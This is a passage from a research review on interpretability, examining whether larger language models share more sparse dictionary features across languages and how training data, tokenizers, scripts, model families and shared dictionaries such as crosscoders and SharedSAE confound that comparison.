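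Karne plots the overlap layer by layer for the 1B and 12B models, which had dictionaries of the same width, and concludes that the pattern holds for them too. The paper gives no average scores for this overlap, but it does give numbers for a related measure.

Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically written labels described content rather than spelling or language. The miss rate is how often such a feature was inactive on the Serbian version of the sentence. The table shows the miss rate at four depths in each model, averaged over the two alphabets and based on labels written by Google's Gemini.

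| Depth in the model | 1B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| About 50% | 35.6% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| About 65% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| About 85% | 53.8% | 32.6% | 26.3% |

In the three deeper layers, the features that English and Russian share extend to Serbian much more often in the larger models. Most of the improvement is between the 1B and 12B models. The 1B model has the lowest miss rate in the earliest layer, but its confidence interval there is wide (8% to 27%).

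Giving every dictionary the same width could explain part of this. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 14 features per number in the activation list for the 1B model and three for the 27B model, so the larger model's dictionary may merge narrow features into broader ones. Broader features should be active on more texts and miss fewer, but they should also miss fewer English paraphrases. At 85% depth, the miss rates for those were 5.9%, 10.0% and 7.9% in order of model size, which is not a downward trend. Merging could still have affected features across languages without affecting English paraphrases, but it would have to be quite selective.

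A miss is not always a failure to recognize a concept. Of the 60 misses checked in the 27B model, only 42% involved a sentence that clearly contained the concept named in the feature's label. In the other cases, the feature may have been responding to something else in the English and Russian versions.

Misses were also more common in languages that are rarer on the web. In the 27B model, the average miss rate over the four layers was 10% for English paraphrases, 15% for Russian, 22% for Serbian in Latin script and 26% for Serbian in Cyrillic. Karne suggests that the model's features work best for the languages most common in its training data. But the dictionaries could have produced the same ranking, since they were trained on a similar mix of text.

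*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) reports overlap scores for all five sizes of Gemma 3 from an earlier, smaller experiment. Karne used 30 English sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and translated them into Serbian with Google Translate. Every dictionary had 65,536 features and a medium L0. The table shows the Serbian results, averaged over the three or four layers tested in each model. Where a comparison had two versions, the score is their average.

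| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different alphabets | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated, different alphabets | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The overlap for the same sentence in two alphabets rises with each step up in model size, but the overlap for paraphrases in different alphabets stays flat. Karne suggests that larger models recognize content across alphabets better but also respond more to the exact choice of words, and that these two effects cancel out. The third row supports this explanation, since paraphrases in the same alphabet overlap less as models get larger.

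After subtracting the baseline, the flat row rises with model size. Paraphrases in different alphabets score 0.07 above unrelated sentences in the 270M model and 0.26 above them in the 27B model. However, much of that increase does not reflect more sharing between alphabets, because the margin for Serbian paraphrases within a single alphabet also grew, from 0.13 to 0.29. The same margin in English was 0.28 in both models, so the smallest model seems to be poor at Serbian. Unrelated Serbian sentences in the same alphabet had an overlap of 0.48, so most of the features active at the end of a sentence had little to do with its content.

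A fairer measure is the margin across alphabets divided by the margin within one alphabet. This ratio is 56% for the 270M model, 78% for 1B, 82% for 4B, 88% for 12B and 89% for 27B. By this measure, larger models share more between the two alphabets, but most of the increase is between the two smallest models.

Coarser dictionaries don't explain this trend well. If the larger models' features were broader, unrelated sentences should have shared more of them, and so should English paraphrases. Instead, overlap fell in both cases, from 0.63 to 0.48 for the paraphrases. Features seem to have become more specific as the models grew, even though the dictionaries had fewer features per activation dimension.

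The experiment has other limits. Karne used only thirty sentences and did not vary the width or L0, and the Gemma 3 models were trained on different amounts of text. Most importantly, both alphabets are used to write the same language, and the only comparisons between English and Serbian used unrelated sentences. The results therefore show that larger Gemma 3 models depend less on the alphabet of a Serbian sentence, but not that they share more features between Serbian and English.

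## Differences in training data and tokenizer

Even with perfectly matched dictionaries, the models could differ in more than size. A larger model is often trained on more text, sometimes in a different mix of languages, and may use a different tokenizer. Any of these differences could change how many features it shares across languages.

Most experiments on these factors measure alignment instead of shared features. Alignment is how similar a model's activations are for a sentence and its translation. High alignment makes shared features more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because a dictionary can assign two similar activations to different features.

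### The amount of text and the mix of languages

More training text seems to increase alignment between languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were each trained on only one language, using a rotation fitted on translated sentences to map one model's activations onto another's. Alignment was stronger when the models were larger, were trained on more text, or were trained on more closely related languages. These are separate networks, so they can't share features as a single multilingual model can. But if the same holds within one model, then size and extra text would both increase alignment in a larger model trained on more text.

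The effect of the balance between languages is harder to predict. A model trained on little Chinese text may reuse English features for Chinese because it has too little text to learn separate ones, or it may never learn that a Chinese word and an English word mean the same thing. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) reports an experiment with clones of English, artificial languages that differ only in their tokens. Models trained on an unequal mix of clones had more closely aligned representations than models trained on an equal mix. The connection was less clear with English and French. A larger model with more balanced training data would therefore not necessarily share more features across languages.

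In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) varied the proportion of translated sentences in pretraining and found almost no effect on alignment, even though translations give a model the same content in two languages. The translations may have sped up sharing early in training, and they reduced the number of neurons specific to one language. If dictionaries also contained fewer language-specific features, the overlap score could rise even with alignment unchanged, because those features add only to its denominator.

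Translated documents matter much more for translation. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing all bilingual documents from the training data cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. (The score, BLEU, measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.) Putting back only the translated documents raised the average to 20.2. Part of the drop came from answering in the wrong language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained without bilingual documents produced German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the original model. A large difference in translation scores between two models is therefore weak evidence that they differ in how much each shares across languages.

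### From 20% to 90% English

Harrasse and colleagues varied the language mix and examined the features directly. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with about 178 million parameters on each of four mixtures of web text. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. They trained each model on 3.55 billion tokens, so a larger share of English left less data in the other languages. Chinese fell from about 710 million tokens in the balanced mixture to about 89 million in the 90% English mixture.

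All the models used the same tokenizer, which the researchers had trained on equal amounts of text from the five languages. They also trained each model's cross-layer transcoder on activations sampled equally from each language, even for models trained mostly on English, so that every transcoder would have enough text in the rarer languages.

The researchers then averaged the features' entropy scores in each layer, giving frequent features more weight. A feature that is equally active in every language scores 1. With every mixture, the average was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the output. A model trained without English, on equal parts of the other four languages, showed the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. So a shared middle region can form without English, and it can also form when four of the five languages each make up only 2.5% of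 the data.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared region is a property of the architecture. Their evidence supports this for the shape of the curve, but the height matters more for comparing model sizes. Two curves can both peak in the middle while one is much higher. The experiment doesn't show how much the height varies between training runs.

Two other results suggest that the mixture does affect sharing, although they point in different directions. The first concerns frequent features (those active on at least 3% of tokens), which the researchers assigned to languages. About 77% of the features assigned to another language were also assigned to English when the training data was 20% English, compared with 84% when it was 90% English. In the balanced model, the other four languages overlapped more with each other (89% on average) than with English, but this gap had nearly closed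 at 90% English. Taken at face value, these figures show that changing only the data made the other languages share more with English. However, they are hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition of a language-specific feature.

The second result comes from prompts about the opposite of "men". In most languages, a group of features for men and women led to the answer. The Arabic prompt activated this group in the models trained on 50% English or less, but not in the model trained on 90% English, so a larger share of English meant less sharing across languages in this case. When the researchers added the missing features' directions to the 90% model's activations, it answered correctly in Arabic.

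### Why the two model sizes don't isolate size

Harrasse and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with four layers and 68.5 million parameters. Its entropy scores were similar across all four layers, with no peak in the middle. The researchers suggest that a model may need a minimum size for the peak to emerge.

The smaller model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and on translations of it into the other four languages. The larger model was trained on web pages, which cover many more subjects. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the smaller one had 1.37 billion tokens and the larger one 3.55 billion.

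Depth is part of size, but a four-layer model might lack a peak even if it had as many parameters as the larger model, because it has few layers to divide into early, middle and late stages. The activation lists may also have differed in length. The paper gives 768 numbers per token for both models, but with a vocabulary of 119,547 tokens, a table storing a starting list of that length for each token would contain about 92 million parameters, more than the smaller model's total.

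Training the four-layer model on the same number of tokens of the web text would remove the differences in data. Adding a model with 12 narrow layers and about as many parameters as the four-layer one would separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

The middle peak also appears in Llama 3.2 1B, which makes it more likely that the pattern is general. But Meta trained this model on its own data with its own tokenizer, and because memory was limited, its transcoder had only about four features per activation dimension instead of 32. Because of these differences, the model can't serve as a third point in the size comparison.

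### Fine-tuning

To see how a model changes when it improves in one language, Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned models on Arabic, Chinese or German and updated the transcoder to match. Features changed most in the late layers, and those that changed a lot tended to make words in the chosen language more likely. Such fine-tuning would therefore affect the overlap score mainly near the output, rather than in the middle layers, where sharing is highest.

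Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, also trained existing models further on ten African languages, one at a time. They measured how similar the activations of different tokens were in the final layer. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity changed by about 0.1 or less in all nine models.

Both studies trained a model on a single language. Training a model to be an assistant, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, involves many kinds of tasks and often several languages, so it could affect feature sharing differently.

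### Does model family matter more than size?

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* compares five models from four families. Each model solved school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers then trained a TopK dictionary on each selected layer, with up to 128 active features per token. The table shows the proportion of those 128 features that were active in both languages of a pair. The last column shows the number of tokens available for training each dictionary, calculated from the paper's totals.

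| Model | Parameters | Layers tested | Shared fraction | Training tokens per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7B | 16–26 | 11–62% | 252,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 11–27 | 4–6% | 46,000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 1–20 | 1–17% | 59,000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4B | 21–34 | 13–51% | 387,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 15–30 | 87–96% | 122,000 |

The shared fraction is higher than the overlap score because its denominator counts only the features active in one language. If both languages activate 128 features, a shared fraction of 62% corresponds to an overlap score of 0.45, and a shared fraction of 5% corresponds to about 0.03.

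At first sight, model family matters far more than size. The two Qwen models have similar averages, while Llama 3.2 3B, which lies between them in size, shares far less than either. The choice of layers doesn't explain this, because the gap remains when the same layers are compared in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B, which both have 28. At layer 16, Qwen shares 11.5% and Llama 5.2%. At layer 26, Qwen shares 62.4% and Llama 4.0%.

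Llama may share more features across languages in its early layers, which the researchers did not test. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found the most widely shared features mainly in the early and middle layers, although features shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers. More sharing in the early layers would raise Llama's overall figure, but its late layers would still differ greatly from Qwen's.

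Llama's low sharing may also be due to its dictionaries, which had 12,288 features and only 46,000 tokens to learn from, or about four tokens per feature. Qwen3 1.7B's had 8,192 features and about 31 tokens per feature. A dictionary trained on as little text as Llama's may learn features for particular phrases, which belong to one language. Phi's dictionaries had nearly as little data and also showed little sharing. Gemma doesn't fit this pattern, because its dictionaries had less data than Qwen's but showed by far the most sharing.

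The texts also differed between models, because each model wrote its own reasoning in each language instead of reading translations of a fixed text. The researchers matched tokens by their distance from the end of the reasoning, so one version might still be calculating at a point where another was already stating the answer. A model that always finishes in the same way would score higher. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 of the 250 for Llama and 151 for Qwen3 1.7B. The Llama figures come from only about nine test problems.

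Gemma's 90% is the least informative figure in the table. In a control experiment, Gemma shared about 90% of its features whether or not the two texts dealt with the same problem. Almost all of its sharing is therefore baseline overlap, and little would remain after subtracting it. (The paper does not subtract a baseline from the shared fractions.)

A difference in how the researchers scaled the activations may have contributed. They trained the dictionaries on standardised activations, in which each number has an average of zero and the same spread, but appear to have counted the shared features on activations at their original scale. If the original activations share a large component, it could put the same features among the top 128 on every token. Meyer and Buys found that the activations of different tokens point in similar directions in most layers of Gemma 3, more so than in Llama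 3 or Qwen3.

Meyer and Buys provide separate evidence that family matters. For 30 languages, they calculated how strongly the amount of web text in a language correlates with how similar the activations of its tokens are to each other. In the final layer, the correlations were:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | −0.88 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
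| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.25 |

A strongly negative correlation means that languages with little text have closely packed activations. The correlation changes by at most 0.17 within a family, and the three families' ranges don't overlap. Although it doesn't measure sharing across languages, it shows how easily mixing families could distort a comparison of sizes. For example, comparing Llama 3.2 1B with Gemma 3 12B would suggest a large effect of size that neither family shows on its own.

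Model families differ in many ways at once, so attributing a result to family doesn't explain it. Meyer and Buys mention several differences that could affect Gemma's activations. Its layers rescale activations both before and after each block, unlike those of Llama and Qwen. It also has a larger vocabulary and was trained partly on images and on another model's outputs. Gemma is also the strongest of the three in many languages, followed by Qwen. The developers haven't published how much of their training data is in each language, so Meyer and Buys estimated the amounts from a public web collection.

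### Changing only the tokenizer

The languages a tokenizer covers share its limited vocabulary. If a language has few tokens in it, the tokenizer splits that language's words into many fragments. To isolate this effect, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models with 1.1 billion parameters each and varied only the tokenizer. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens but was built for 419, 20, five or two languages, so those covering fewer languages had more tokens for each. With each kind of tokenizer, the researchers trained four bilingual models, pairing English with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. For comparison, they trained the other 23 models on one language each.

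The alignment score is the proportion of sentences whose translation is a better match than any other sentence, in both directions. Tokenizers built for fewer languages gave much higher scores in the first nine layers. In the remaining seven, scores were high with every tokenizer. For English and German, the score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. Chinese was an exception, as its score fell when the tokenizer covered two languages instead of five.

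A different tokenizer would probably change an overlap score averaged over all layers more than it would change the score of the highest layer. Comparisons of model sizes that use averages are therefore more sensitive to tokenizer differences.

The researchers also tested whether the models used the same neurons to recall a fact in two languages. For example, they switched off the 100 neurons that contributed most to recalling a fact in English and measured how much worse the model became at recalling it in French. They then measured the damage to French recall from switching off the 100 neurons that contributed most to the French version. They subtracted the damage done by switching off neurons for an unrelated fact from both figures, then divided the first by the second. A result of 1 would mean that the English neurons mattered as much to French recall as the French neurons did.

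For French, this ratio was 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer and 0.56 with the two-language one, about 1.6 times as high. For Arabic it rose from 0.10 to 0.33, about 3.3 times as high. German rose less, from 0.51 to 0.61, and Chinese changed little. Changing the tokenizer alone had these effects on measured sharing, and the model's size stayed the same. The measure uses neurons rather than dictionary features, and few comparisons would involve such different tokenizers, but the effect is as large as the difference Anthropic reported between model sizes.

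A better tokenizer also produces a better model, partly because the same number of tokens covers more text. With the five-language tokenizer, the models were trained on 20% to 48% more text than with the 419-language one. Von Rad and colleagues estimated that among models of equal quality, about three quarters of the increase in alignment would remain, as would between half and two thirds of the increase in shared neurons. They trained only one model for each combination of languages and tokenizer, so the figures do not include variation between training runs.

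Greater alignment did not help the models apply what they learned in one language to the other. The researchers compared how well bilingual and monolingual models predicted text in a language after reading the same number of tokens in it. The average benefit of adding a second language differed by less than one percentage point between tokenizers. A model can therefore share more features across languages without getting better in its weaker language.

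Balancing a tokenizer's training text across languages doesn't make it split their words equally either. Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on the same amount of text in each language, but it still split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English words. In Arabic, 89% of the fragments had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English. More of the first layers' work went into putting Arabic words back together, which left fewer layers for sharing features across languages.

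### Tokens that two languages have in common

Tokenizers also differ in how many tokens two languages share. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) varied this across 24 small bilingual models, four for each of six language pairs. It kept the way the tokenizer splits text the same and changed only which tokens the two languages shared. For example, "actor" is a word in both English and Spanish. In one setting both languages use the same token for it, and in another each has its own.

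The four settings were:

- the two languages share every token that occurs in both;
- they share only the half with the most similar meanings;
- they share only the half with the least similar meanings;
- they share none.

The researchers took activations from a middle layer and compared each token's average activation in the two languages. In models that shared all tokens, or only those with similar meanings, the activations matched better for tokens that mean the same in both languages than for tokens that don't, by 1.3 to 5.1 standard deviations. In models without shared tokens, the difference was only 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations.

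When the four pairs of distant languages shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings, those tokens had more similar activations across the two languages than tokens with the same meaning did, because they were shared. A dictionary trained on such a model might well find a feature that is active in both languages but represents a spelling rather than a meaning. Subtracting a baseline would remove only part of this effect, because a text and its translation have more spellings in common than two unrelated texts do.

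Kallini and colleagues then trained each model on an English reasoning task with three possible answers and tested it in the other language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would give 33%.

| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings | Dissimilar meanings | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75 | 74 | 75 | 43 |
| German | 69 | 70 | 69 | 35 |
| Turkish | 49 | 56 | 52 | 38 |
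| Chinese | 63 | 60 | 56 | 36 |
| Arabic | 61 | 61 | 49 | 33 |
| Swahili | 48 | 49 | 43 | 34 |

What the models learned in English helped little in the other language when the two languages shared no tokens. In Chinese and Arabic, shared tokens with meanings similar to their English ones helped more than other shared tokens, although they made up a much smaller part of the text. These tokens are often English words that appear in Chinese or Arabic writing.

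These results do not necessarily contradict those of von Rad and colleagues, who found that the tokenizer hardly affected transfer between languages. Von Rad and colleagues changed how finely the tokenizer splits each language, while Kallini and colleagues changed whether the languages use the same tokens. The studies also measured different kinds of transfer. One measured better prediction of ordinary text, and the other measured the use of a skill in a language in which the model had not practised it.

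### The effect of script

Languages with different scripts have few tokens in common under any tokenizer. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by converting text into the Latin alphabet, which leaves the words and their order unchanged. For each version of a language, they selected the neurons and dictionary features that were active mostly in that version, and compared the selections.

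In Llama 3.2 1B, the features selected for Hindi in its own script had little in common with those selected for Hindi in Latin letters. Across languages, the overlap between the original and romanized text was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between the romanized text and English was close to zero. Changing the word order had much less effect, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The separation between scripts was also present in the larger Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, even though they were better at translating the romanized text.

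These figures are very different from the overlap of 0.73 that Karne found between Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters, probably mainly because the studies counted different features. Karne included every active feature, while Verma and colleagues selected only features tied to one language, which would exclude a feature for rivers that is active in every language and script. Their result shows that features tied to one language depend heavily on its script, but not that most features do. Serbian is also commonly written in both alphabets, whereas a model has probably seen much less Hindi in the spelling a conversion program produces.

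Script can also affect how much a model gains from being larger. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes, from 467 million to 1.03 billion parameters, on eight languages. At each size, they trained one model on text in the original scripts and another on the same text in Latin script. The Latin-script models did better at tasks across languages, and the researchers report that this advantage grew with model size.

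The growth was uneven. On the reasoning task that Kallini and colleagues used, the average lead for six of the languages fell from 3.4 points in the smallest models to 3.2 in the middle ones. Zhang and colleagues measured performance rather than shared features, but their results suggest that a trend with model size found for English and Spanish may not hold for English and Russian.

### Which way each difference pushes

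The table gives the likely effect on a comparison if the larger model differs from the smaller one in each of these ways.

| The larger model has | Likely effect on the measured trend | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More training text | Exaggerates it | Moderate, from alignment between separate models |
| A larger share of non-English text | Could go either way | Weak, with conflicting results |
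| More translated documents | Little effect, perhaps a slight exaggeration | Moderate, from one controlled study |
| Fine-tuning that the smaller model lacks | Unknown, but probably strongest in the late layers | Weak |
| More vocabulary for the weaker language | Exaggerates it, mainly in the early and middle layers | Strong for alphabetic languages, at one model size |
| More tokens common to both languages | Exaggerates it, partly through shared spellings | Strong for alignment in small models |
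| A different architecture or training recipe | Unpredictable, and possibly larger than the effect of size | Moderate |

The table omits script because both models were tested on the same texts. Script can still affect the size of the trend, so results for pairs that share a script, such as English and French, should be kept separate from results for pairs that don't, such as English and Chinese.

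The best-supported effects of these differences would mostly make a larger model appear to share more features across languages, because developers tend to train larger models on more text and rarely give them a worse tokenizer. Tokenizer differences don't affect the comparison of the two Gaperon models, but differences in the amount of training text could. The published information about Anthropic's two models doesn't rule out either kind of difference.

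## One dictionary for several models, and measures without a dictionary

When each model has its own dictionary, a difference between the models' overlap scores may come from the dictionaries. Researchers can avoid this by training one dictionary on all the models at once, or by measuring sharing across languages without a dictionary.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on the activations of two or more models together. Researchers run the same text through every model and collect the activations at matching positions. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are two models' activations at the same point in the text, the crosscoder computes

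$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^A x_A + W_{\text{enc}}^B x_B + b)$$

$$\hat{x}_A = W_{\text{dec}}^A f + b_A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = W_{\text{dec}}^B f + b_B$$

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the models can have activation lists of different lengths. But both decoders use the same list of features, $f$. Training reduces the sum of the two reconstruction errors while keeping few features active.

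A feature therefore has one activation at each position but a separate direction in each model. If its direction is long in the large model and close to zero in the small one, the feature mostly describes the large model. Longer activation lists tend to give longer directions, so a comparison between sizes needs a correction. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, add up the absolute values in each direction and divide by the square root of the number of activation dimensions. A feature's share for model A is then

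$$\text{share}_A = \frac{\lVert d_A \rVert_1/\sqrt{n_A}}{\lVert d_A \rVert_1/\sqrt{n_A} + \lVert d_B \rVert_1/\sqrt{n_B}}$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its two directions and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the models' numbers of dimensions. Yu and colleagues trained crosscoders on a 1.5B model, before and after it learned from a larger one, together with the larger model. With two different 7B models in that role, only 42 and 30 features had more than half of their total length in the 7B model.

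The single list $f$ makes it very hard to measure how much each model shares features across languages. The overlap between the features activated by an English paragraph and those activated by its Chinese translation is one number for both models together. Yu and colleagues point out that the list doesn't show which model activated a feature. They solved this for two versions of the same model by feeding one version's activations into both encoders, then doing the same with the other version's. This only works for models whose activation lists are the same length, so it can't separate a 1.5B model from a 7B one.

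Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, got a separate result for each model by estimating each feature's effect in that model. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on three saved versions of BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, taken after 6, 55 and 341 billion training tokens. For each version and language, they estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject. They then took the ten most important features for each language and counted how many each pair of languages had in common.

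The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, slightly lower at 55 billion for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and much higher at 341 billion. The model size, tokenizer and dictionary were the same throughout, so more training can increase measured sharing without any change in size. Better task performance doesn't fully explain the increase, because the model was already about as accurate at 55 billion tokens as at 341 billion.

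But much of the overlap with Hindi came from features for punctuation and parentheses. Even a feature that affects the answer in two languages may represent very little of what the sentences mean.

### Features that suit both models

A crosscoder tends to learn features that are useful for both models, because a feature they share reduces the reconstruction error for both instead of only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tested this effect on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The crosscoder learned these 102 later than the shared ones.

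They also tried a variant that reserves some features for each model and prevents the other model's decoder from using them. It found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. But it usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive.

This preference could hide an effect of size. Suppose a large model has one feature for largeness in every language, while a small model has separate ones for English and Chinese. The separate features can describe both models fairly well, because both can use the large model's single direction as their decoder direction for that model. If the crosscoder learns the separate features, the score won't show that the large model shares one feature across languages.

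*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two models with the same training data but different architectures. For many features, a standard crosscoder learned directions of similar length in both models, which would normally mean that the models share those features. But the two directions were often nearly at right angles, so Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common.

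The angles are weak evidence about whether a feature is common to two models. Separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so the same concept can easily point in unrelated directions. Zhou and colleagues had to fit a rotation before they could use one model's activations in another. A better test is whether the feature activates on the same text when each model is run on its own.

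Direction lengths can also mislead in the opposite way, by making features look more specific than they are. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, warns that this happens when training splits one shared mechanism among several features. It therefore accepts a crosscoder's results only if there are at least twice as many specific features as in a null comparison.

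### SharedSAE

SharedSAE, the method that Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, gives each model its own list of active features. Its training works as follows:

1. Each model's tokenizer splits the same text, and a program finds the shortest stretches that begin and end at a token boundary in every model. The activations come from the last token of each stretch.
2. Each model's own encoder turns its activations into 32,768 numbers, one for each feature in the common dictionary.
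3. The method scales each model's list to the same length, adds the lists together and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Half of the time, it uses the list of one randomly chosen model instead of the total.
4. Each model's own decoder reconstructs its activations from the 128 chosen features, using that model's values for them.
5. Each decoder also reconstructs its model's activations from the values that every other model gives those features.

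The choice of features in step 3 is

$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{N} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

where $a_m$ is model $m$'s list and $N$ is the number of models. The division matters because the models' activations differed in scale by up to three orders of magnitude. Without it, Gemma 3 accounted for 93% of the total and practically chose the features for every model.

Training reduces the following quantity, in which $E$ is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the original activations:

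$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m, \hat{x}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} E(x_{m'}, \hat{x}_{m \to m'}) + \frac{1}{32}\mathcal{L}_{\text{dead}}$$

The first sum is each model's error when it uses its own values, and the second is the error when it uses another model's. The last term keeps features from going dead.

Using one model's list half of the time prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. After training, researchers can run English and Chinese text through one model, record its 128 active features at each position, and calculate that model's overlap score. They can then repeat this for another model with the same dictionary.

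Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on four models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The table shows the proportion of the variance in each model's activations that three kinds of dictionary reproduced.

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| SharedSAE, one model at a time | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
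| Crosscoder | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

SharedSAE averaged 96.6% of the separate dictionaries' score. The crosscoder fitted every model worse and failed on Gemma. A crosscoder that fits one model this much worse than the others would be useless for comparing them.

For a comparison of model sizes, a common dictionary has several advantages. The number of features, the number active at each position and the training text are the same for every model. If a feature has split into an English version and a Chinese one, both models' scores are based on the same split. Retraining with a different seed would still change the features, but it would probably move both scores in the same direction, so the difference between them should vary less. (With three seeds, the explained variance differed by at most 0.003, but Ognev and colleagues did not measure overlap between languages.)

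The main disadvantage is that step 5 pushes the models to use the same features on the same text. If two models activate the same features on an English paragraph and the same features on its Chinese translation, their overlap scores are identical. In one of the paper's tests, dropping the second sum from the training objective lowered the median correlation between two models' activations of the same feature from 0.87 to 0.70, while the models' reconstructions of their own activations hardly changed. So part of the agreement came from the training method. A SharedSAE trained on a small and a large model would probably understate the difference between them, and repeating the training without the second sum would show by how much.

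SharedSAE also didn't fit all four models equally well. Gemma lost about 5% of the variance explained by its separate dictionary, and Llama lost less than 2%. If a large model lost more than a small one, and mostly lost activity specific to one language, its overlap score would be too high.

SharedSAE has been tried only on four small models and English text, so it has not yet been used to study the effect of model size or feature sharing across languages. On the English text, the four models had an average of 59 of the 128 features in common when features were selected separately for each model.

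### Comparing activations directly

Measures that use the activations themselves avoid the choice of dictionary altogether. The most common one is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. To compare English and Chinese in one layer of a model, researchers run $n$ sentences and their translations through it and average the activations over each sentence. This gives two tables, $X$ for English and $Y$ for Chinese, with one row per sentence. After subtracting each column's average,

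$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a table's entries. The score is 1 if the Chinese activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the English ones. It compares the pattern of similarities among the sentences. If the model treats two English sentences as similar, CKA is higher when it also treats their translations as similar.

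Zhou and colleagues used CKA on their single-language models. Across 36 language pairs, the average score in the last layer was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 after they shuffled the sentences so that none was paired with its translation. The shuffled score varied between languages. In the middle layer, English scored 0.81 with Amharic and 0.80 with Uzbek, and shuffling lowered these scores to 0.41 and 0.25. The raw scores are almost equal, but much more of the Amharic score is unrelated to translation.

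The effects of model size and training data are also hard to separate in these models. Those trained on 5 or 10 MB of text have 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 or 1,000 MB have 125 million. CKA rose with each increase in text, including the two that left model size unchanged, so comparing the 10 MB and 100 MB models doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Other measures compare nearest neighbours. One finds the $k$ sentences whose activations are most similar to a given sentence's in English, does the same in Chinese, and calculates the proportion that appear in both lists. A related measure, the alignment score of von Rad and colleagues, checks whether a sentence's translation is its best match. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) applies the same kind of test to neuron activity in Llama 3.1 8B.

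Models of similar size can differ considerably on such measures. *MEXA* (2024) compares alignment scores from parallel text for several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 scored highest, and Llama 3.1 scored substantially higher than Llama 2. Most of these differences must come from training data and methods, because the models are so close in size.

As Zhou and colleagues note, a few directions in which the activations vary strongly can dominate CKA. If one of those directions represents sentence length, a model could get a high score while sharing few features for meaning.

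### How width and depth raise the scores

Larger models usually have longer activation lists and more layers, and both can raise similarity scores without any real similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) explains how this happens.

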